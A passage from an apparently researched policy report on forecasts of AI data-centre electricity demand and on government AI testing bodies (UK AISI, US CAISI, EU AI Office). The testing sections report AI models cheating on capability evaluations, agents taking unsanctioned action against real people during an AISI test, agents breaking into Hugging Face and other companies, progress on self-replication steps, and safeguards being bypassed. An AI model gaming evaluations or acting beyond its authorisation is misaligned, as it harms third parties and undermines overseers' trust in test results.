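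If a server working at full capacity draws its full rated power, a 150 MW site would average 84% of its peak when training and 36% when running inference. Over a year, it would use about 1.1 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) for training or 0.5 terawatt-hours for inference.

To project future demand, forecasters also need to know how many chips there will be. Some buy forecasts of chip shipments from market analysts. Epoch AI and EPRI instead extrapolated from training compute, and Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* summarizes the result. They assumed that the compute for the largest training runs grows 4.2x a year, that hardware becomes 33–52% more efficient each year, and that training runs get 10–20% longer. Longer runs spread the same work over more time, so they need less power at once. With the middle of each range, power grows by:

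4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15) ≈ 2.6x a year

The largest training run would need 1–2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4–16 gigawatts by 2030, up from about 100 megawatts in early 2025. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

### From connection requests and building sites

A trend in chips can't tell a grid operator in Texas whether the next data centre will be in Texas or Ohio. For that, planners look at actual projects. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) describe three scenarios for the United States, which differ in how many projects developers finish by 2030:

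| Scenario | Projects in operation by 2030 | Data centres' share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Most of those under construction and 25% of those in advanced planning | 9% |
| Medium | All of those under construction, 75% in advanced planning and 10% in early planning | 13% |
| High | More of the planned projects | 17% |

The completion rates are judgements, and they matter a lot because developers propose far more than they build. In Texas, where record peak demand is 85 GW, requests to connect large electricity users rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026. Data centres accounted for about three-quarters of the 2024 total.

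Many of these requests overlap. A developer can apply to several utilities for one project and build wherever it gets connected first, so the same data centre may be in several queues. Developers also often ask for larger connections than they initially need.

Britain has a similar backlog. According to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, about 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* looked at the planning status of individual projects and found that British capacity was on course to rise from about 1.6 GW to 4.9 GW by 2030, an increase equal to only about 7% of the 50 GW.

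### The main projections

RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025) projected that AI data centres worldwide could need 327 GW by 2030, the highest of the prominent projections. The others differ in scope and in whether they measure power or annual energy, so readers can't compare the results directly.

| Source | Date | Starting point | Coverage | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | December 2024 | Equipment shipments | US, all data centres | 6.7–12% of electricity in 2028 |
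| RAND | February 2025 | Growth in chip supply | World, AI only | 68 GW in 2027, 327 GW in 2030 |
| EPRI and Epoch AI | August 2025 | Trends in chips and investment | US, AI only | More than 50 GW in 2030 |
| EPRI | February 2026 | Construction pipeline | US, all data centres | 9–17% of electricity in 2030 |
| IEA | April 2025, updated 2026 | Server shipments | World, all data centres | About 950 TWh in 2030 |
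| Smith and colleagues | June 2026 | Equipment shipments | US, all data centres | 649 TWh in 2030 (521–843) |

RAND and Epoch AI used similar growth rates, and most of the difference between their 2030 projections comes from their figures for 2025. RAND's projection rises by 69% a year between 2027 and 2030, and EPRI reports that RAND took a rate of 70% from earlier work by Epoch AI's researchers. EPRI and Epoch AI applied 70% growth to a starting figure of 10 GW in 2025 and got 140 GW worldwide in 2030. RAND expected AI data centres to add 10 GW in 2025 alone, roughly doubling the total.

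RAND's projection now looks much too high. Growing from 68 GW to 327 GW would require adding an average of 86 GW of capacity a year. According to the IEA, analysts estimate that current production of the specialized memory in AI chips can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. Manufacturers are building more factories, but to meet the projection they would need to roughly triple output almost immediately.

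The IEA's and Epoch AI's projections of AI power use are closer than their different units suggest. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use about 465 TWh in 2030, an average of 53 GW. Epoch AI and EPRI projected more than 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide, which is consistent with the IEA's figure if data centres use about half their peak power on average. This agreement is useful evidence because the IEA relied on shipment forecasts from the research firm Omdia, while Epoch AI and EPRI extrapolated several trends in chips and spending.

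The IEA and Berkeley Lab disagree more seriously. Berkeley Lab's central estimate for the United States is about two-thirds of the IEA's total for the whole world, although the IEA put the US share at 45% in 2024. The IEA's 2025 projection for the United States was about 430 TWh. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference between this and Berkeley Lab's estimate to different assumptions about shipments. They also count all the world's custom AI chips, such as Google's, as being in the United States because they have no data on how many of these chips are installed elsewhere.

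### How the projections have held up

The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres used 485 TWh worldwide in 2025, up 17% from 2024 and in line with the agency's projection. This is encouraging but a weak test of the projection, because the 485 TWh figure is itself largely a model estimate. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta used about 110 TWh in 2024, roughly a quarter of the world total, and the IEA had to estimate Amazon's use from its water consumption.

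Estimates of past demand change too. Berkeley Lab now estimates that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, at the low end of the range it published in December 2024. It is at the low end mainly because analysts reduced their count of the AI chips shipped in 2023 and 2024, and because the lab now assumes inference servers use less power.

Forecasts for 2030 have mostly gone up or stayed the same. EPRI's range in *Powering Intelligence 2026* is 60% higher than its previous one. The lowest projection Epoch AI and EPRI made in 2025, 30 GW of AI capacity in the United States, already looks too low. It was based on annual investment in AI data centres reaching $525 billion only in 2032, but the IEA reports that leading data-centre companies plan to spend $715 billion in 2026, largely on data centres.

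The IEA's projection depends on a sharp slowdown in growth. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, but the IEA expects it to roughly triple over the following five years, which is about 25% a year. If 50% growth continued, these data centres alone would use more than 1,100 TWh in 2030, exceeding the IEA's projection for all data centres. The memory shortage is a good reason to expect slower growth through 2027, but a weaker one for 2029 or 2030, when new memory factories should be running.

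### Where the figures enter official plans

| Plan or publication | Main source for demand | Role of forecasting groups |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab's work for the US Department of Energy | Shipment data from IDC and Omdia | None listed |
| Texas connection queue | Developers' requests | None |
| IEA projections | Omdia's shipment data | Epoch AI's data on chip efficiency and Middle Eastern projects, outside the main demand model |
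| UK target for 2030 | A model by McKinsey | Epoch AI is among the model's sources |

The US Department of Energy funds Berkeley Lab's estimates, and the Congressional Research Service reports them to Congress. Berkeley Lab combines its projection with a forecast from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, to express data-centre demand as a share of all US electricity. On these figures, data centres would use 11.8% of US electricity in 2030 and account for a third of the growth in demand between 2024 and 2030.

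If data centres use as much electricity as Berkeley Lab expects, NERC's forecast implies that all other use will rise 24% in six years. That would be a big change, since total US demand was nearly flat for more than a decade before the recent growth. NERC's total may instead include more data-centre demand than Berkeley Lab expects. If other use didn't grow at all, Berkeley Lab's estimate would be about 14% of the total. Because the share depends on the assumed total, EPRI's medium scenario gives data centres a higher share (13%) than Berkeley Lab's central estimate, but probably less electricity, around 590 TWh.

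RAND's high projection also appeared in the press and in an official publication. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* quotes RAND's warning that a single training site could need 8 GW by 2030 if "current training compute scaling trends persist". The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, used RAND's worldwide figures in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. It wrote that AI data centres may need up to 327 GW, "driven by continued exponential growth" in chip supply. Readers could easily take that growth as a fact rather than a condition of the projection.

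### The UK's 6 GW target

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set a figure of at least 6 GW of AI-capable data-centre capacity by 2030 in its 2025 roadmap. The supporting analysis is in its *Compute Evidence Annex* (2025). McKinsey estimated how much businesses and consumers would use AI and how much training would cost, then converted spending into power using an estimate of running costs per watt. Its sources for AI demand include Epoch AI's work and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that forecast very rapid AI progress.

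In McKinsey's medium scenario, British data-centre demand reaches 6.3 GW in 2030. This is close to the government's target for AI, but it includes about 1.8 GW of traditional computing, which leaves roughly 4.5 GW for AI. The target could still be reasonable, because demand is higher in another scenario and McKinsey left out major growth in training frontier models in Britain. But if officials arrived at the target by rounding 6.3 GW down, they used a forecast for all data centres to set a target for AI alone.

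The expected shortage is also uncertain. DSIT warns of a gap of up to 5 GW by 2030, based on McKinsey's highest demand projection and a supply of 3.3 GW. With medium demand, the gap is 3 GW. If planners resolve delays to grid connections, as in McKinsey's more favourable supply scenario, supply reaches 5.3 GW and the gap with medium demand falls to 1 GW.

DSIT described the modelling as preliminary and not an agreed government forecast. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, was less cautious in July 2025: "We forecast that the UK will need at least 6GW".

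DSIT's 6 GW figure covers only the power for computing equipment, so cooling and other building loads would raise the peak to between 6.6 and 7.8 GW, or 15–17% of Britain's current peak demand. DSIT also assumes that 1 GW can run a million high-end chips at 1,000 watts each, which leaves no power for the rest of the server. EPRI and Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia's newer B200 uses close to 2,000 watts with its supporting equipment. On that basis, 6 GW would run 3 to 4 million chips instead of 6 million.

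One of DSIT's international comparisons wrongly gives 945 TWh as the amount of electricity that AI-optimized data centres will use worldwide in 2030. That figure is the IEA's projection for all data centres, and the IEA now expects AI-focused ones to use less than half as much. DSIT's April corrections to its *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026) revised the estimate of greenhouse gas emissions but did not fix this mistake.

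Technology and energy officials could settle such differences in the UK government's *AI Energy Council*. The science and energy secretaries jointly chair the council, which their departments set up to address AI's growing demand for energy.

### Why careful estimates still differ

Columbia Business School (2026) attributes the spread in published projections to uncertain efficiency gains, inconsistent reporting and different methods. Berkeley Lab tested how much some of its own assumptions matter by changing them separately:

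| Change to the central estimate | US data-centre electricity in 2030 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 TWh | −11% |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 TWh | −9% |
| 15% more custom AI chips | 664 TWh | +2% |
| Inference servers work harder and draw more power when idle | 782 TWh | +21% |

The largest change in the forecast comes from assumptions about how companies run their servers, which outsiders know little about. Berkeley Lab cut its estimate of how heavily inference servers are used from 40% to 20% after industry experts said the old figure was much too high. Experts also suggested that idle servers in commercial data centres might draw 50% of their rated power, while a hardware designer at a chip company supported the lab's figure of 20%. Measurements at working data centres would probably improve the forecast more than better data on chip sales.

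Busier servers use more electricity but don't necessarily need larger grid connections. Smith and colleagues calculate that data centres would need 148 GW of connections to draw the electricity in their central estimate if they used half of their connected capacity on average, but about 99 GW if they used 75%. Emissions estimates depend mainly on total consumption in terawatt-hours, whereas planners need to know peak demand to size a substation.

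Efficiency is hard to predict partly because small differences compound. After five years, a given amount of computing needs about half as much power if efficiency improves by 52% a year as it does if efficiency improves by 33%. Efficiency also affects how people use AI. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but video generation, reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query.

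The balance between training and inference affects where power is needed. Frontier training has needed very large sites, while companies can spread inference over many smaller ones and sometimes move it to places with spare electricity. Berkeley Lab assumes training's share of AI server power falls from about 35% in 2024 to 20% in 2030. EPRI cites a report that OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training and $2 billion on inference in 2024, so the split at a frontier developer can be very different from the average.

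Chip counts can also mislead planners. Between successive forecasts, analysts cut the number of AI chips they expected companies to ship in 2030 by as much as half, while raising their revenue forecasts. They expected each chip to be more powerful, so a planner who looked only at the number of chips might have wrongly concluded that demand was collapsing.

### Building too much or too little

The top and bottom of Berkeley Lab's range for 2030 differ by 322 TWh, equivalent to about 37 GW running around the clock, or some 37 large reactors. If utilities built for the top and demand came in at the bottom, data centres would not need that capacity, and other customers could pay for it through their bills. The loss would be smaller if electric cars, heating or factories used the spare power.

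Building too little power infrastructure leads to delays, higher prices and, in the worst case, shortages. It also pushes developers to build their own gas plants. The IEA estimates that a data centre relying on its own gas plants needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand, because it has no grid as backup. By 2030, 15–27 GW of such plants could supply data centres, mostly in the United States. Satellite images show that developers have started clearing land or building for only about a fifth of the planned American projects.

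A data centre can lower electricity prices where the power system has spare capacity, because it helps cover the fixed costs of existing plants and lines.

Developers and households have different reasons to worry about these errors. An AI data centre costs $40,000–50,000 per kilowatt including its chips, five to ten times as much as a nuclear plant. Leaving the chips idle for lack of power is very expensive, so a developer has good reason to request connections early, in several places and for more power than it expects to need. Households may have to pay for this caution, though they gain little from it.

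Better forecasts would be of limited help. Smith and colleagues note that chip forecasts become especially uncertain beyond existing orders, which extend six months to two years ahead. But a utility that needs a gas turbine in 2031 has to order it now.

### Deposits, tariffs and staged connections

Many grid authorities are therefore changing who can join the connection queue and who pays if a project fails. They can require developers to pay a deposit and show progress, such as securing land. Some connect projects in the order they are ready rather than the order they applied. These rules discourage duplicate requests because each request costs money.

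A deposit has to be fairly large to work. A deposit of $100 per kilowatt would be about 0.2% of the cost of an AI data centre, so a large technology company could easily pay it several times over. It would mostly deter speculators who have a site but no customer. A larger deposit that developers lose if they withdraw would discourage duplicate requests more effectively, but it would also favour the richest companies.

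For projects that do get connected, special tariffs can reduce how much other customers pay for unused equipment. For example, a data centre that reserves 200 MW but uses only 80 MW pays for 160 MW if its tariff sets a minimum charge at 80% of reserved capacity. The contract has to last long enough for the utility to recover its investment, and the utility needs a guarantee in case the company goes bankrupt.

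Utilities can limit the amount at risk by approving connections in stages, for example by connecting the first 100 MW of a 500 MW site and approving more only as the servers arrive. This suits data centres because operators fill them gradually, but a developer planning one very large training run may need assurance that the full amount of power will be available before it starts building.

Grid operators can also offer faster connections to data centres that agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. During those hours, the data centres can run on batteries or their own generators, or delay some of their work. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) looks for American sites that could supply enough power by 2030 and recommends reusing existing infrastructure. Both approaches reduce how much new equipment utilities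 have to order before they know how much demand there will be.

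## Government testing and monitoring bodies

Governments also collect some AI data themselves. Britain began testing frontier models in 2023 and the United States in 2024, and since August 2026 the European Union has had the legal power to demand access to them. Government bodies mostly measure what models can do and how well their safeguards work. Officials still depend largely on Epoch AI and commercial data for information on training compute, chips and data centres.

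| Body | Resources | Access to models | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Roughly $80–90 million a year | Voluntary agreements | Frequent test results and one trends report |
| CAISI (US) | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 | Voluntary agreements | Few test results since June 2026 |
| AI Office (EU) | More than 140 staff, over 40 of them in AI safety | Can demand it by law | Mostly guidance for companies |

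The figure for the British AISI's budget comes from two comparisons that roughly agree. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes the loan, which brings CAISI to $15 million, and reports that AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

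### AISI's trends report

Developers give AISI access voluntarily, in some cases before they release a model. AISI can't order a company to do anything. The UK government's agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all include commitments to work with AISI, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by its director, Beaumont (2025). For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

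The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, is the closest thing any government has to an official series on AI capabilities. It draws on tests of more than 30 systems since November 2023 and covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI usually ran each task ten times per model.

| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result |
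|---|---|---|
| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Score on open-ended biology questions | 40% below experts (2022) | 60% above experts (2025) |
| Success on simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% for two models (summer 2025) |
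| Expert time needed to get past a model's safeguards | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

Some of these results need careful interpretation. The experts scored only 38% on the biology questions, so a score 60% higher than theirs is about 61%. The comparison of safeguards covers just two models and one kind of misuse, and AISI eventually got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

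AISI does not name models or companies in its charts, and it withholds details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse. Withholding test details is easy to justify, and leaving out names probably helps keep companies cooperative. But outsiders can't recalculate the trends or find out whether one developer accounts for most of the progress. They can do both with METR's time horizons, because METR publishes a result for each named model. AISI's charts also generally follow the best model so far, so their trend lines can't fall even if newer models do worse.

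AISI warns readers not to treat the report as a forecast. It also thinks its results may be too low, because it often can't fine-tune the models and doesn't always give them as much computing time or as many tools as they could use. In one AISI experiment, two weeks of improving a model's instructions and tools raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Trends in test results therefore depend partly on how much effort testers put into improving the models' performance.

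The executive summary is less careful than the rest of AISI's report. It states that "performance in some areas is doubling every eight months", but the underlying chart shows the length of cyber tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate. AISI also calls eight months an upper bound on the doubling time. Liz Kendall's April 2026 claim that "AI model capabilities" were doubling is worded similarly, so her speechwriters may have taken the imprecise phrase from AISI.

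### AISI's results in 2026

AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions of the trends report. *Updates on AISI's work* lists no second edition as of late October 2026, but many shorter publications update parts of the first.

AISI's trends report used outside data to measure the gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Open models were four months behind on an index from the benchmark company Artificial Analysis, and up to eight months behind on METR's tasks. In July 2026 AISI published its own measurement for cyber tasks. It found that recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

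The December trends report described models struggling with realistic attacks that require several steps. By spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. A minister relying on the report would have had an outdated view of the risk within about five months.

AISI also found problems with how models are tested. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes a high score harder to interpret. Another study found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent can use changes both its measured ability and "how fast the frontier appears to move".

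Testing can be dangerous too. During what AISI called a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI disclosed the incident, changed its security and in October published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved this way. A government that tests dangerous capabilities itself also has to pay to contain them.

### CAISI and the halt to its publications

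CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Commerce Department. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its job as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and international competition in AI.

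The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has good formal access to models. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may provide versions with weaker safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

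In June 2026, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let CAISI publish its research where possible, arguing that open results help other researchers and developers. Earlier that month, President Trump had ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. With these changes, the US government may know more about AI than before but tell the public less about it.

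The halt was partial. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a week after The Wall Street Journal reported on the restrictions, and NIST lists a CAISI assessment of the model. In July, AISI and CAISI released a joint assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it was behind the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. If CAISI can still publish on Chinese models but not on American ones, its public work will no longer be a balanced record of AI progress.

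CAISI has also lost much of its leadership. The White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Some critics quoted by ABC News fear that political pressure could change or suppress CAISI's findings, while others think a closer link to the president could bring it more influence and money.

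CAISI's influence seems limited so far. Transformer reports that it apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the government restricted the model, but that the results had little effect on the decision. Congress could make the centre's position more secure. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee advanced a bill in June to establish it in law. The bill would raise its funding to $20 million, which is still less than a quarter of AISI's budget.

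### The EU's legal powers

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can get information that Epoch AI has to estimate, including a developer's calculation of training compute when a model crosses the Act's threshold. In the first year, before it could enforce the rules, the Commission only received information from developers and held technical discussions about compliance.

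*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the AI Office's powers that took effect in August 2026. The Office can require a company to provide documents, such as its technical records and information about its training data. If these are not enough, or if the AI Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a company to fix a problem, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. If a company offers to reduce a risk voluntarily, the Commission can make that promise legally binding.

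Before then, the AI Office had to ask companies for access to their models. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that Europe had learned about it "from a corporate blog".

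The Commission has begun to use its new powers, mainly to ask questions:

- It sent its first formal requests to more than 30 developers, asking about their security and copyright practices, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.
- By October it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked other companies. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, since it has an exemption for research.
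- On 6 December it was still assessing the two companies' replies. Formal investigations could begin that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

As far as is publicly known, the AI Office has not yet forced a company to give it access to a model for evaluation. The power to do so matters most for measuring capabilities, because documents mostly cover what the developer chose to test.

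Staffing is one constraint. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI safety unit had more than 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission will also rely on contractors for some technical work and has invited bids, including for a contract to test AI agents.

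### Smaller institutes

Countries with less money can share the work. In May 2026, AISI and the Australian AI Safety Institute agreed to develop good testing practices together and share research findings. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which NIST describes as a group of government bodies from ten members, including Canada, Japan, Kenya and the EU.

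This arrangement makes sense for a country without a major AI developer, because companies have little reason to give every government early access. It would also make results easier to compare. But if most of the network's members adopt the same testing methods, they could all repeat the same mistake. An Australian official who sees similar results from several institutes should check whether each one ran its own tests.

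### What governments still take from outside

Government testers use outside methods, data, software and staff. Besides METR's time-horizon method, AISI used Epoch AI's compute estimates in a chart of how a model's persuasiveness changes with its training compute. The estimates covered models whose developers had not disclosed the figure. AISI relied on them even though it had privileged access to many frontier models, so either the companies had not told it how much compute they used or it couldn't publish what it knew.

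Besides its work with AISI and the European AI Office, METR belongs to a research consortium that NIST set up. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that at least one government unit, which it does not name, uses Hawk, METR's software for running large numbers of tests. In 2024, AISI funded Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about how soon AI might automate their work.

Outside organizations also use government testing tools. Governments, companies and academics use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and METR switched to it for its January 2026 time-horizon update. Staff move between the groups too. The AI Office's early safety recruits included a researcher from AISI and another from Oxford and RAND, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

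No government body appears to publish a counterpart to Epoch AI's data on compute and chips. Several have parts of one:

| Government body | What it collects or tracks | Why it does not replace Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Developers' compute figures for models that cross the EU threshold | Confidential, and excludes chips and models kept out of the EU |
| CAISI | Competition between the United States and China | No public database of compute |
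| Berkeley Lab, for the US Department of Energy | AI servers and their electricity use | Relies on commercial shipment data |

The United States came close to collecting more data from AI developers under the reporting requirements in President Biden's 2023 executive order, but President Trump revoked the order. A new reporting rule would give officials better data on the largest American developers. It would not cover Chinese companies, so the government would still need estimates to compare American and Chinese AI, as CAISI is supposed to do.

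### Building capacity or borrowing it

The usual argument for testing inside government is that officials can see things outsiders can't. They can use classified information, work with intelligence agencies and, in the EU, fine a company that refuses access. AISI also runs exercises with national security officials to prepare them for new AI capabilities. Much of this would be hard for an outside group to do.

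But organizations outside government sometimes have better access to the companies. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and received nonpublic information about how the companies used them. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. AISI, by comparison, said that for its trends report it had connections to versions of the models, often without being able to fine-tune them. But METR depends on the companies' goodwill, and any of them could refuse next time, so the EU's legal power is more valuable when a company has something to hide.

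Accountability is another argument for government bodies. Legislators can question the ministers in charge of AISI, although they may not get a useful answer. In February 2026, a member of the UK Parliament asked whether the government thought current risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, described AISI's purpose and its work with companies but did not answer the question.

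Outside groups are less accountable to voters but can publish results that ministers dislike. After the administration restricted CAISI, Americans would have had far less evidence about American models in the second half of 2026 if METR and Epoch AI had not been publishing. AISI publishes much more than CAISI, including details of its own testing incident, but how much it publishes also depends on ministers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, according to Transformer. Her role helps AISI's findings reach the top of government but makes AISI less independent of the people who use them.

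Governments should do their own testing where it requires secret information or could help attackers. For public trends in compute, chips and costs, using Epoch AI's data and paying for occasional checks is probably cheaper than building a copy of the database. Relying on a single small organization is risky because it could lose its funding or change its priorities. A government could reduce this risk by keeping dated copies of the data and employing a few people who understand the estimates well enough to continue them.

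### Whether government and outside results are independent

Government and outside results can check each other even when the testers share a method. If METR accidentally included too many easy programming tasks, AISI's separate cyber tasks would not have the same fault. The two sets of tasks might still share other faults, and cheating by the tested models is a current example. AISI found it in its cyber evaluations, METR found it in apparently successful attempts at its own long tasks, and CAISI has written about it. Before anyone looked for it, cheating could have raised scores at all three, and people would have taken the agreement between their results as evidence that the scores were accurate.

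Shared staff are a smaller problem, because someone who moves from AISI to Brussels can also spot weaknesses in AISI's work that an outsider would miss. Joint publications are easier to misread, because readers may count the same finding twice. The AISI and CAISI assessment of Kimi K3 is one piece of evidence, even though bodies from two governments published it.

Independent checks would be most useful when the checker has information that the organization being checked lacks. The European Commission, for example, could compare the compute figures that developers report with Epoch AI's estimates for the same models, then publish the average error and whether it is growing, without revealing any company's figure. Developers' own figures should be much more accurate than Epoch AI's estimates, so the comparison could show whether Epoch AI's estimate of compute growth is biased.

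## How officials judge the credibility of outside forecasters

Officials rarely explain why they trusted one outside estimate more than another. There seems to be no published survey or interview study of how they choose between groups such as Epoch AI and METR, so most of the evidence is indirect. Members of Congress have complained in writing about the quality of AI safety research, and the International AI Safety Report labels some of its sources. Government contracts and grants also suggest whom officials trust, though an agency may hire METR mainly because few other groups can do the work.

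Officials can ask whether a group's work has passed peer review, who pays for it, how close it is to AI companies, whether it publishes its data, what evidence it has seen and how its past forecasts turned out. A group can do well on some of these tests and badly on others.

### Peer review

In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST, which was setting up the US AI Safety Institute and planned to fund outside research. According to a statement from the Office of Rep. Foushee (2023), they wrote that findings in AI safety research were "often self-referential" and that researchers had not revised them in response to expert criticism. They also complained that researchers disagreed about the field's definitions. They asked NIST to award the money transparently and to brief them on its plans.

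The letter did not name the groups that NIST meant to fund. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023) reports that, according to two unnamed people in AI research and policy, one was RAND. A footnote in the letter cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research without academic peer review. The same article quotes a RAND spokesperson, who said that the committee had misrepresented the report and that it had been through RAND's usual checks, "including peer review".

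Both sides could be right, because they seem to have meant different things by peer review. At a journal, an editor with no stake in the paper chooses the reviewers and can reject it. RAND arranges the reviews of its own reports and decides whether to publish them. That process can catch many mistakes, but it gives an official less assurance that the reviewers were free to block a report's publication.

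In a brief public response, NIST confirmed that it had received the letter and said it would reply "through the appropriate channels", according to AIPressRoom. On 19 December it asked outside experts and companies for advice on standards for testing AI models, but it is unclear whether the letter prompted this. In February 2024, Data & Society's *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* cited the letter to support its claim that AI safety tools and methods lack scientific validity, and urged NIST to build agreement on better ones. The complaint did not stop NIST from working with groups like METR, which belongs to the research consortium that NIST set up.

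Peer review is often too slow for trend data. If an official had waited a year for a journal to check METR's seven-month doubling time, the figure would have been sound for the earlier period but out of date, because METR's estimate for recent models was by then about four months. Reviewers also cannot tell whether a trend will continue, though they can find mistakes in how researchers fitted the curve.

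Outsiders can reanalyze a forecaster's work, as ErnestScribbler did with METR's time horizons. This is a faster substitute, but it is less dependable because volunteers choose what to check and METR does not have to respond to them.

### Who pays

Epoch AI relies mainly on donations and publishes those of $70,000 or more. They include five grants from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) between March 2025 and October 2026, totaling about $34.6 million, of which $22.7 million came in October 2026. Coefficient Giving has also been a major funder of the Forecasting Research Institute and of RAND's work on AI.

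METR has a more varied list of donors. It names AISI, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and several foundations, including Pew and Schmidt Sciences, but not Coefficient Giving. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), RAND received support for parallel work on testing AI systems for misuse.

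Critics object that the same donors fund the research, the think tanks that cite it and some of the people who advise governments on it. The House members' word "self-referential" fits that complaint. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the main donors behind Coefficient Giving, was an early investor in Anthropic, so the money isn't entirely separate from the AI industry.

Donors can affect what officials read by choosing which research to fund, even if they never interfere with the results. If a donor pays for excellent data on how fast AI is improving and nobody pays for equally good data on why businesses abandon AI tools, a minister would get a lopsided picture even if every published figure were correct.

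Forecasting groups defend their credibility mainly through disclosure and their results. In *Why donate?*, METR argues that independent funding lets it pursue the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. The same page describes a randomized trial in which METR found that experienced open-source programmers consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped them. METR would have had little reason to publish this finding if it only wanted to make AI look powerful.

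Epoch AI names its donors and publishes its database, so people who distrust the donors can recalculate the trends. The donor list doesn't cover paid work for clients, so officials checking Epoch AI's ties to companies also need to read its separate list of engagements.

AISI's support for METR is mixed evidence of METR's credibility. It suggests that government specialists think well of METR's work, and AISI has adopted METR's time-horizon method. But if a minister asked AISI whether METR was reliable, AISI would be assessing a group it helps fund.

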